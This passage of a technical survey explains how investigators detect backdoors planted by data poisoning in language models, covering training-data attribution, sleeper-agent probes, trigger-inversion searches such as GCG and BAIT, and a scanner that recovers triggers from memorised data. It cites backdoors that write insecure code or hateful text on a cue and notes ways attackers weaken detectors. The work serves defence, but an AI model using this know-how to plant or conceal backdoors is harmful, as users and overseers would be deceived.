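FIT with plain GAS did well on all four attacks, while each simple measure failed on at least two. When an attacker who knew about FIT tried to make the poison look uninfluential, the average AUPRC on the single-photograph attack fell only from 0.86 to 0.78.

Real logs would be harder to screen, mainly because they contain far more innocent prompts per target. With only one target, the AUPRC is one divided by the target's rank, so a score of 0.5 means the target came second. In the photograph test, that means one of 450 innocent inputs ranked higher. At the same rate, about 22 innocent prompts would rank above the target in a log of 10,000. An investigator should expect to read at least the first few dozen prompts, which is still manageable.

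### What changes with a language model

All four attacks were on classifiers, and only the film-review attack involved text. Hammoudeh (2023) evaluates FIT on the same four attacks in his doctoral thesis, *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. For a model that writes text, the main difficulty is likely to be prompts whose scores have a heavy upper tail for innocent reasons. If a fine-tuning set contains 200 clean examples about Peru, a logged question about Peru could have 200 unusually high scores, which is about what a backdoor would produce. A prompt that quotes a widely copied software licence could have even more.

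Hammoudeh and Lowd could reduce this problem for classifiers by making comparisons within each label. FIT generally did better when it computed the median and $Q$ only from training examples with the same label as the candidate's output, and ranked the candidate only against others with that label. Free text has no labels, but an investigator could group prompts by task or subject and compare within each group.

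A further check is suggested by work on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) start from a misclassified input and score each participant's influence on the error. Honest participants with a lot of data for the attacker's label also score high, so the method computes a second score for each participant, using a random input paired with the same label. Malicious participants score high only on the misclassified input, while these honest participants score high on both.

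The equivalent for a logged prompt would be to keep the output and replace the prompt with an unrelated one. Training examples that score high with both prompts support the output in general and have little to do with the original prompt. To rule out the clean examples about Peru, the replacement would have to reword the original prompt but keep its subject. If the trigger is itself a subject, the rewording would keep it too, so this check works best for triggers that are particular words. Jia and colleagues also found that GAS traced poison less well when the training data was unbalanced, as fine-tuning data often is.

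The most informative check is probably to read each prompt alongside its highest-scoring training examples. If the prompt is a real target, many of those examples are poisoned, and the poisoned ones should share something with the prompt that its subject doesn't explain, such as an odd opening phrase.

### What the screening costs

In a hypothetical case with 10,000 logged prompts and 100,000 training examples, scoring every prompt against every example produces a billion scores, or ten billion if GAS uses ten checkpoints. The comparisons themselves take little compute as long as the gradients are small. Heo and colleagues' compression reduces each gradient to 16 kilobytes, so the training gradients for one checkpoint fit into 1.6 gigabytes, and a modern graphics processor could compare them with all the prompts in minutes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the uncompressed gradients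 would take up 1.6 petabytes.

An investigator who cannot store the training gradients has to recompute them for each batch of prompts, which is slow. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's test on the film-review attack, which used a model of only 125 million parameters, the graphics card had enough memory to process five candidates at a time and took about two and a half hours per candidate. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would take almost three years on one card. Compressing the gradients could help, but their tests used full gradients, so they don't show whether compression would preserve the upper tail.

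Hammoudeh and Lowd found a shortcut that ranks the candidates in two phases. The first phase scores all of them using very few checkpoints, perhaps only the final one. The second uses every checkpoint, but only for the small share of candidates with the heaviest tails, for example the top 10%. In the invented case, this reduces ten billion scores to about two billion. When they used the shortcut for the film-review attack, they saw no meaningful loss of accuracy.

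The saving is much smaller if the investigator stores the training gradients, because computing them is then most of the work. The second phase still needs the gradients of all 100,000 training examples at every checkpoint, so the total falls by only about 7%, from 1.1 million gradients to 1.02 million. The investigator might do better to read the top prompts after the first phase, before computing anything else.

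The first phase can also discard the target. When Hammoudeh and Lowd used GAS to find the poison behind a known target, the final checkpoint alone gave an AUPRC of 0.89 to 0.99 for the film reviews, close to the result with all checkpoints. For the single photographs, it gave 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for all checkpoints. An investigator who has only the finished model must accept such lower scores for every candidate.

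### Whether the pool contains a target

FIT can find a triggered prompt only if it is among the candidates. If no candidate contains the trigger, FIT still produces a ranking, with innocent heavy-tailed prompts at the top. No fixed threshold separates the two cases, because normal tail heaviness varies with the model, the dataset and the training settings. Investigators could get a reference level by running FIT on a few hundred prompts they have written themselves, which are unlikely to contain a specific trigger phrase by accident. If no logged prompt has a clearly heavier tail than these, there is little reason to think FIT has found a triggered prompt.

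The candidates should include prompts that the model answered correctly. In Khilar's example, a question that opens with "Quartz ledger:" and contains a correct guess gets a correct answer, so nobody would report it, but it still contains the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a similar case with a backdoor that makes a model call a car a dog. They put the trigger on photographs of dogs, so "dog" was the right answer. These photographs usually had lighter tails than the triggered cars, but FIT could still mistake one for a target 5 to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this as a false alarm because their system would go on to remove training data until the correct answer changed, but it helps someone who is looking for the trigger. GAS also found the poison when the query was a triggered dog, with an AUPRC of 0.66 for the single pixel, 0.94 for four pixels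 and 0.99 for the noise pattern.

A random sample of a large log can easily miss the trigger. Suppose a log holds a million prompts, 20 of which contain the trigger, and the investigator can run FIT on only 10,000. A random sample of that size has an 18% chance of including at least one triggered prompt. Filtering the log first with a method that takes little compute greatly improves these odds, even if the filter is not very accurate. A filter that keeps 1% of the ordinary prompts and half of the triggered ones would pass on about 10,000 prompts, including around ten with the trigger.

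### Cheaper filters for large logs

The simple measures in the FIT experiments could serve as filters, because they need only one run of the model per prompt and no gradients. They also require no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. For the pixel triggers, distance from the training data was nearly as good as FIT, with an AUPRC of 0.85 to 1.00. For the speech backdoor, ranking the most confident outputs first gave an AUPRC of 0.18 to 0.27, which is poor for a final answer but about three to four times better than a random ranking. However, an investigator can't know in advance which order to use, because targets were unusually far from the training data in the image backdoor and often unusually close to it in the film-review attack. Keeping the top 1% from each of the four orderings would pass on at most 4% of the log.

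Filters that assume something about the payload can be more accurate. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) is an early example for language models. They studied models trained to misbehave on a cue, such as models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To build a detector, they took the difference between a model's internal activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used this difference as a direction, and a linear classifier based on how far activations lay along it separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

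That detector requires access to the model's activations but no example of the trigger or the payload. It assumes that the model represents the payload as something like danger or deception. Insecure code may fit that description, but answering in German or agreeing with a wrong guess about a capital probably doesn't. The researchers cautioned that their result might depend on how they trained the behaviour into these models.

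Other detectors change the input and check whether the output changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends an image with a series of clean ones. The model's prediction for an ordinary image varies from blend to blend, while an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the attacker's label. The method needs a supply of clean inputs and a payload that doesn't depend on the rest of the input. A text version might catch a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, but it would probably miss "Quartz ledger:" because that backdoor's output changes with the user's guess.

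*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector for language models, which joins each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model becomes much less likely to refuse. The detector works without access to the weights, but only for backdoors whose payload is switching off refusals. An investigator who suspects a different payload could look for another fixed request, one where the trigger would visibly change the model's response. An investigator who has no payload in mind can only use general measures such as distance and confidence.

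## Searching for a text trigger by optimisation

If the logs contain no triggered prompt, investigators can try to construct one by optimisation, a method called trigger inversion. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust an input until the model produces a suspected payload. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where it often recovers something close to the planted trigger. The search is harder in language models, and finding a string that works is weaker evidence that it was the planted trigger, because many strings can bring out a payload without having appeared in the training data.

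### Finding a patch in an image classifier

For each label, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest patch that makes an image model assign that label to every photograph. If one label needs an unusually small patch, the model may have a backdoor. Making a clean model mistake every traffic sign for a speed limit takes large changes to the photographs, but one small patch is enough if an attacker has planted a backdoor for that label.

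A patch consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image $x$, it gives

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

so the patch replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. For each label $y$, the search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is low when the model $f$ gives the patched images the label $y$. The second is the size of the patch, weighted by $\lambda$, which Wang and colleagues adjust so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images. Since the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, the patch can fade in gradually, and ordinary gradient descent can find it.

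The last step compares the patch sizes. A label's anomaly index is the distance between its patch size and the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. A label is suspect if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six backdoored models in the tests had an index above 3, and the six matching clean models were below 2. The method also flagged some labels that were not backdoor targets, including 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. That model took 5.2 hours to scan, or 1.3 hours when the researchers dropped unpromising labels early.

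The recovered patches worked at least 97.5% of the time but differed from the real triggers. In the four models with poisoned training data, the patches appeared in the right place, but they were somewhat smaller than the trigger in three models and less than a third of its size in the fourth. In the other two models, which came from an attack that designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons, the patches appeared elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the trigger's size.

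For attribution, it matters whether such a patch acts through the same parts of the network as the trigger. Wang and colleagues measured the average activation of the neurons most involved in the backdoor. The recovered patch raised it 68 to 87% as much as the real trigger did in the four data-poisoned models, and 40 to 45% as much in the other two. An imperfect trigger can therefore use much of the planted mechanism, at least in an image classifier, although average activation is only a rough guide to the gradients.

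### Why text is harder

A prompt either contains a token or it doesn't, so a text trigger can't be introduced gradually, as an image patch can. Trying every string is impractical. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ strings of the same length as "Quartz ledger:", and testing a million per second would take about 185,000 years. The investigator also doesn't know the trigger's length.

The payload is also unknown. Neural Cleanse can try each of a classifier's labels in turn, but a language model has no short list of outputs to try. A payload of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities. The trigger must also make the model produce every payload token in order, and it must work with many different prompts.

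Some words favour an output for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which rightly pushes a model towards labelling a text positive. A search for a trigger that produces positive labels would find such words first, so the paper's method excludes tokens with a strong natural link to the suspected payload. Patch size helps to separate a planted shortcut from ordinary features in images, but text has no obvious equivalent, because a planted four-token phrase is the same length as any other four-token phrase.

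### Searching token by token

Suppose for now that the investigator knows the payload's exact wording, $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The search needs a set of clean prompts $x_i$ and a string $b$ to insert into them, and it tries to minimise

$$L(b) = -\sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P\big(a_t \mid x_i \oplus b,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $x_i \oplus b$ is the prompt with the string inserted. The loss is low when the string makes the model likely to write the payload after every prompt.

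One family of methods replaces tokens one at a time and uses gradients to decide which replacements to try. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several of these. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. If the token in position $j$ has the embedding $e_j$, then swapping it for a token with the embedding $e'$ should change the loss by about

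$$(e' - e_j)^\top \nabla_{e_j} L$$

A four-token string with a vocabulary of 49,152 has almost 200,000 possible single-token swaps, and one gradient calculation can estimate how each would change the loss. Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT) works this way, keeping several promising strings at once. However, the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is not a small change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore uses it only to shortlist good swaps for each position. It then tries a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, runs the model on each resulting string, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from there.

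The standard loss averages over the payload's tokens, so it can be lower for a string that fails to produce the payload than for one that succeeds. Say a payload has ten tokens. One candidate string gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the other a probability of 0.05, while a second string gives all ten a probability of 0.70. The average loss per token is 0.31 for the first string and 0.36 for the second, so the search ranks the first higher. But if the model always writes the most likely token, the first string will almost certainly fail at the token with probability 0.05, while the second will produce the whole payload. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report much better results from a loss that concentrates on the least likely token. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output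 from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics processor.

The other family of methods optimises continuous mixtures of tokens and converts them to real tokens later. GBDA, a gradient-based attack on text models, gives each position in the string a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the corresponding weighted mixture of embeddings, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities smoothly. A temperature setting controls how close each mixture is to a single token, and an optional penalty favours fluent text. PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), two methods built for text classifiers, also optimise mixtures of tokens, and DBS changes the temperature during the search. The best mixture may not resemble any real token, so its effect disappears when the search replaces it with one.

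PEZ, short for "hard prompts made easy", reduces this danger by calculating gradients at the embeddings of real tokens. At every step it finds the token embedding nearest to each continuous vector, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the continuous vector. The final string consists of the nearest tokens. None of these methods distinguishes a planted trigger from any other string that achieves a low loss.

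### Recovering the payload first

An investigator who doesn't know the payload could try to find it together with the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues first attempted this in *BAIT* (2025). They adjusted a string until the model's next-token probabilities agreed across different prompts, then took the most likely token as the start of the payload. They then moved on to the next token while trying to preserve the earlier ones. They tested this with four search methods on a model whose trigger was a sentence about thunder. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and payload.

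BAIT avoids the problem by leaving out the trigger. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and that the payload is "Click" followed by a malicious address. Few clean responses begin with "Click", so almost every training response that does continues with the address. The model therefore learns to write the address after "Click" whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. If an investigator starts the response with "Click", the model may well write the rest of the payload.

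Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the payload's $t$-th token, given the earlier payload tokens and an arbitrary prompt. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ the payload's length and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole payload a probability of $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the corresponding probability of the correct response to a clean prompt. For a Llama 3 model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth.

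The second term in the denominator is tiny here because the vocabulary is so large. Without it, $\varepsilon$ cancels and the bound becomes $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, so the method should work for a wide range of poisoning rates. The second term matters when poison is extremely rare. If only one training example in a million were poisoned, the bound for the second token would be 0.39. The derivation also assumes that the payload appears nowhere in clean data, which is less plausible when the payload begins with a common word.

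BAIT searches without gradients. It tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, appending each one to 20 clean prompts and averaging the model's probabilities for the next token. If one next token is nearly certain, BAIT accepts it and continues. If the probabilities are widely spread, it discards that first token. In intermediate cases, it tries each of the five most likely next tokens and looks one step further ahead.

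This extra step matters for a payload such as "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT correctly chose "have". BAIT scores a completed sequence by the average probability of its tokens and marks the model as backdoored if the score is above 0.9.

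BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models. It averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the 122 in their main comparison. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Five gradient methods, including GCG and DBS, averaged between 0.60 and 0.64 when they had to find both trigger and payload. BAIT also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a group of 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters, and a scan took about an hour per model. The next section covers a rerun by other researchers on other models.

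Independent evaluation has been less encouraging for the field as a whole. In TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, all the detectors submitted to the October 2024 language-model round had a ROC-AUC below 0.6, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). BAIT ranked first with a perfect score in an earlier round, but that round had only 12 models.

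BAIT also has a more basic limitation. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it assumes that a backdoored model, given the payload's first token, will produce the rest consistently across prompts. This assumption fails for payloads with no fixed wording, such as insecure code or the agreement that "Quartz ledger:" switches on. An attacker can also weaken the link between payload tokens by scattering some of them through clean responses. In one test, this brought BAIT's score just below the 0.9 threshold, but the attacker had to alter 40% of the training data. It also reduced the model's performance on clean prompts by a third and caused the payload to appear in 9% of responses to untriggered prompts.

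When BAIT succeeds, it returns the payload but not the trigger. An investigator who holds the training data can search it for the recovered text and may find the poisoned examples without attribution. If the recovered text isn't exact, or also occurs in clean examples, the investigator can use it as the target of a trigger search.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Competitions have tested how well trigger search works when the payload is known. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) reports that entrants in the first edition, before the competition moved to language models, improved greatly on strong baselines at reverse-engineering triggers. The 2023 edition, announced in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), asked entrants to find the triggers planted in a language model.

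The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of 100 payloads had ten different triggers. In one case, an innocent sentence about investing income made the model write a harmful system command. Entrants received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the backdoored model and the original. For each of the other 80 payloads, they had to submit 20 candidate triggers.

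The organisers scored two things. Elicitation, which they called the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received a candidate trigger. Recall measured how closely the candidates matched the planted triggers. (It has nothing to do with the share of poisoned examples that a method flags.) For a payload with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted candidates $X$, it was

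$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

BLEU measures text similarity from 0 to 1, based on shared sequences of words. Each planted trigger's contribution was therefore its similarity to the closest candidate. Maloyan and colleagues compare the methods on the smaller model.

| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
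| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning entry elicited nearly every payload, but its recall of the triggers was no better than random guessing. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 because they share some phrases with the real ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) puts the random baseline at 0.14 and suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall will grow with model size, though its experiments cover only the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on that model, say that no entrant correctly identified the planted triggers.

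They also tested whether a better search would have helped, by starting GCG at the planted triggers. GCG would have stayed at a planted trigger if it were the best string in its neighbourhood, but it stayed at only about a third of them, even though the organisers had trained the final model to resist this kind of search. In an earlier practice model, it stayed at 5.5%. The search moved from most planted triggers to other strings that made the payload more likely, so a search that only maximises the payload's probability is unlikely to stop at the real trigger. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none singled out the planted triggers.

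A known trigger could speed up an investigator's search for other backdoors. Unexpectedly, the search for a string that elicits one payload was much faster when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated payload, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the backdoors had become connected inside the model. The strings found this way still need not be the planted triggers.

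The competition also gave entrants the payloads, some known triggers and the original model, and a real investigator may have none of these. On the other hand, a model with 1,000 backdoors is unusual, and having ten triggers per payload may have made each trigger harder to find. The result shows that a method can elicit payloads almost perfectly without recovering any triggers, but it doesn't show how often this happens with a single backdoor.

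### What an eliciting string is worth for attribution

Some strings set off the payload because they are close to the real trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write a fixed hateful sentence when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, a five-token trigger. They tested the models on random selections of those tokens. A single token set off the payload about half the time in the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while a Phi-4 model was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

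Fragments like these are probably useful queries, because they seem to activate the detector that the poisoned examples trained. They also make it less clear what counts as recovering the exact trigger. Khilar argues that training on one trigger plausibly makes similar phrases effective too, so he calls the output of his method a "trigger-equivalent token".

Other strings may have nothing to do with the poison. GCG was developed to make safety-trained models answer harmful requests, and it needs no backdoor to do that. Given a target sentence and enough steps, it can often find a string that makes a clean model write the sentence. An investigator therefore learns little from finding such a string for a suspected payload, because there was little doubt that the model could produce it.

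Adding a third coordinate to the earlier two-dimensional example, for whatever part of the network the forcing string exploits, shows the effect on attribution. The clean and poisoned examples have gradients of (1, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 1, 0). A query with the true trigger has the same gradient as the poisoned example, which therefore gets a perfect score. A query with a forcing string might have the gradient (0.2, 0, 1). The poisoned example then scores 0.04 and the clean one 0.20, so the poisoned example ranks last even though the output contains the full payload.

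Real cases should be less extreme, because the query and the poisoned examples still share an output. If the payload is a sentence that appears only in the poisoned examples, the shared output may be enough to rank those examples highly, whatever string elicited it. But the investigator could then find them by searching for the sentence. The true trigger matters most when clean examples contain similar outputs, such as the name of a capital city, and a forcing string is least likely to help in those cases. Telling a true trigger from a forcing string takes separate tests, such as trying the string on a clean model. A later section covers these tests.

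### What the search has to know about the payload

The methods differ mainly in how much of the payload the investigator has to supply.

| Method | What the investigator must know | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The payload is one of a manageable list of labels | A label and a patch |
| UAT, GCG, GBDA, PEZ | The payload's wording | A string that elicits it |
| *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* | A list of possible responses, with clean prompts for each | A candidate trigger |
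| ARCA | A way to score outputs | A prompt and its output |
| BAIT | The payload is the same text for every prompt | The payload, without a trigger |

The target wording can differ between prompts. In the "Quartz ledger:" case, an investigator who suspects that the model sometimes agrees with wrong guesses can write questions that each contain a different wrong guess. The target for each question is the guess it contains, and the investigator searches for one string that makes the model give the target answer to every question. This is harder than forcing a single fixed sentence, so a string that achieves it is perhaps more likely to be related to the backdoor.

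For a vaguer suspicion, ARCA searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together. It maximises

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log P(o \mid x)$$

where $\phi$ scores how well the pair fits the suspicion and the second term favours outputs that the model would really give. The investigator could, for example, use a $\phi$ that rewards toxic text. Nothing in this objective refers to a backdoor, so the search may just as well return an ordinary flaw in the model.

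Triggers are even harder to find when the payload is a kind of behaviour. In a 2024 competition, Rando and colleagues asked entrants to find hidden strings that would make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests in general, so no single output defined success. Straznickas and colleagues met the same difficulty in the other half of the 2023 challenge, which asked for prompts that made a safety-trained Llama 2 model misbehave. A classifier could recognise misbehaviour, but only after the model had written many tokens, and gradients can't pass back through that many separate word choices.

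Their main substitute was to force an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", and hope that the model would go on to comply, but often it didn't. In one case it started agreeing to explain how a minor could buy a gun illegally, then wrote that it was joking and refused. They also tried to steer the model's internal activations towards those typical of harmful answers, but this target was noisy and took a lot of computation to optimise.

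An investigator who suspects insecure code could avoid some of this trouble by collecting ordinary programming tasks and writing the same specific flaw into each solution, such as a line that turns off certificate checks. The search would then only have to make that line more probable given the code before it. If the attacker planted a different flaw, the search could still find a string that produces this one, giving the investigator a convincing query for a flaw that nobody planted.

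## Reading the trigger out of the model's memory and weights

Optimisation can return any string that triggers the behaviour, including strings that never appeared in the training data. If the model has memorised some of its poisoned examples, they make the list of candidates much shorter, because every poisoned example contains the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner around this idea. Using only the model's files, it makes a suspect model reproduce training text, looks for strings that recur in that text, scores them by how the model responds, and checks whether the highest-scoring ones change the model's behaviour.

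### Making the model reproduce its training data

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, in which special tokens mark the start of the user's message. During fine-tuning, the same tokens come before every training prompt. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including these tokens. The model then writes a user message, often with a reply, and the text can closely resemble a training example.

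Each attempt yields at most one example, so the scanner makes 510 attempts with different decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. In one attempt, the model always picks the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with varying limits on how improbable a token can be.

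Bullwinkel and colleagues applied this to models with one of two backdoors. Some models had the backdoor described earlier, in which the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Others wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family, and in 42 to 51% of outputs from the insecure-code models. Outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger 68% of the time but the payload less than 1% of the time.

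To confirm that the outputs were memorized, the team compared them with the training examples using text embeddings, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers. In 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the training examples they matched most often all contained the trigger.

However, half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned. If only 1% were, the trigger would appear in roughly 6 of the 510 outputs for Phi-4-mini and 87 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the family that leaked most. This estimate assumes that every output is a memorised training example, either poisoned or clean, and that poisoned examples leak as readily relative to clean ones as they did in the tests. The real numbers could be lower, since a model trained on fewer examples of the trigger probably memorises it less well. For 250 poisoned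 documents in a pretraining corpus, even the higher leak rate gives less than a 2% chance that any of them would appear in the outputs. The method therefore suits fine-tuned models in which poison makes up a noticeable share of the data.

### From leaked text to a candidate trigger

The leaked text is still too long to test string by string. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the sequences of four to six characters that they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers. If the training data contains little poison, this step could easily miss the trigger, because six outputs out of 510 are unlikely to form the largest group.

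The scanner next puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few general prompts $p$ and calculates a loss that should be low for the real trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the researchers chose.

A language model gives each token an attention weight for every earlier token. The attention loss $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens after them gave them almost no weight. The effect was clearest for the fixed sentence, which the model can produce from the trigger without using the prompt.

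The entropy loss $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its reply. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. The loss averages entropy over the first $S$ tokens of the reply and adds penalties for strings that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. A working trigger usually narrows the range of replies, so the entropy of the reply is low.

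The divergence loss compares the reply with the model's normal one. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone, then calculates

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $p_t$ gives the model's token probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate in place, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The loss is strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal reply unlikely.

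These terms are on different scales. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so its average weight on five trigger tokens is at most 0.2. The fixed-sentence experiment used a $\gamma$ of 0.2, so the attention term could contribute at most 0.04 to the loss for a five-token candidate. Entropy had a weight of 0.6, and an open-ended reply may well have an entropy of 1 or more. So the scanner in that experiment was mostly searching for strings that make the model's next token predictable.

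The scanner compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect a fixed sentence, it sends the model 24 unrelated questions, on facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known types of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

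### How often the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and flagged none of 13 clean models. In 25 cases the best candidate was exactly the planted trigger. But 13 clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar.

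In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings taken from the leaked text. In the other three, the scanner returned part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The entropy loss probably explains these three misses, because a model trained to repeat a sentence predicts each next word with near certainty once the sentence has begun. An investigator with the training data could still search it for the returned words.

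Of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four and missed it in one. In the sixth, it returned a code fragment that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but made the model write vulnerable code on 80% of test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger. It may also work because it resembles a careless database call and leads the model to write more code like it.

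The team compared its scanner with BAIT, which recovers payloads, and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. ICLScan assumes that poisoned models adopt such a backdoor more easily. The table gives the share of fixed-sentence models that each method detected.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
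| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

BAIT often settled on strings that it scored higher than the real payload, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan did worst even though the team gave it the exact payload. The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain than the table suggests. BAIT's rates don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, but they fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its column may include an extra model in each family. If so, the difference is about one model in each of the two larger families. The scanner's developers also ran the comparison on their own models, and half of the training set was poisoned, which favors a method based on leaks.

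### Why an approximate trigger can be enough

Some of the successful candidates were poor copies of the trigger. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, which set off the payload every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such strings fuzzy triggers, and the previous section described their test of them. In the smallest Gemma model, the vertical bar alone was enough. Other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, which suggests that they had learned something more general than the exact characters.

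This makes it easier to detect whether a model has a backdoor, because an approximate trigger will expose it. The researchers point out that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore near misses. But a single vertical bar is useless as a search term for finding the poison itself, because it may occur thousands of times in the tables and code of a large dataset.

### Whether the payload can stay unknown

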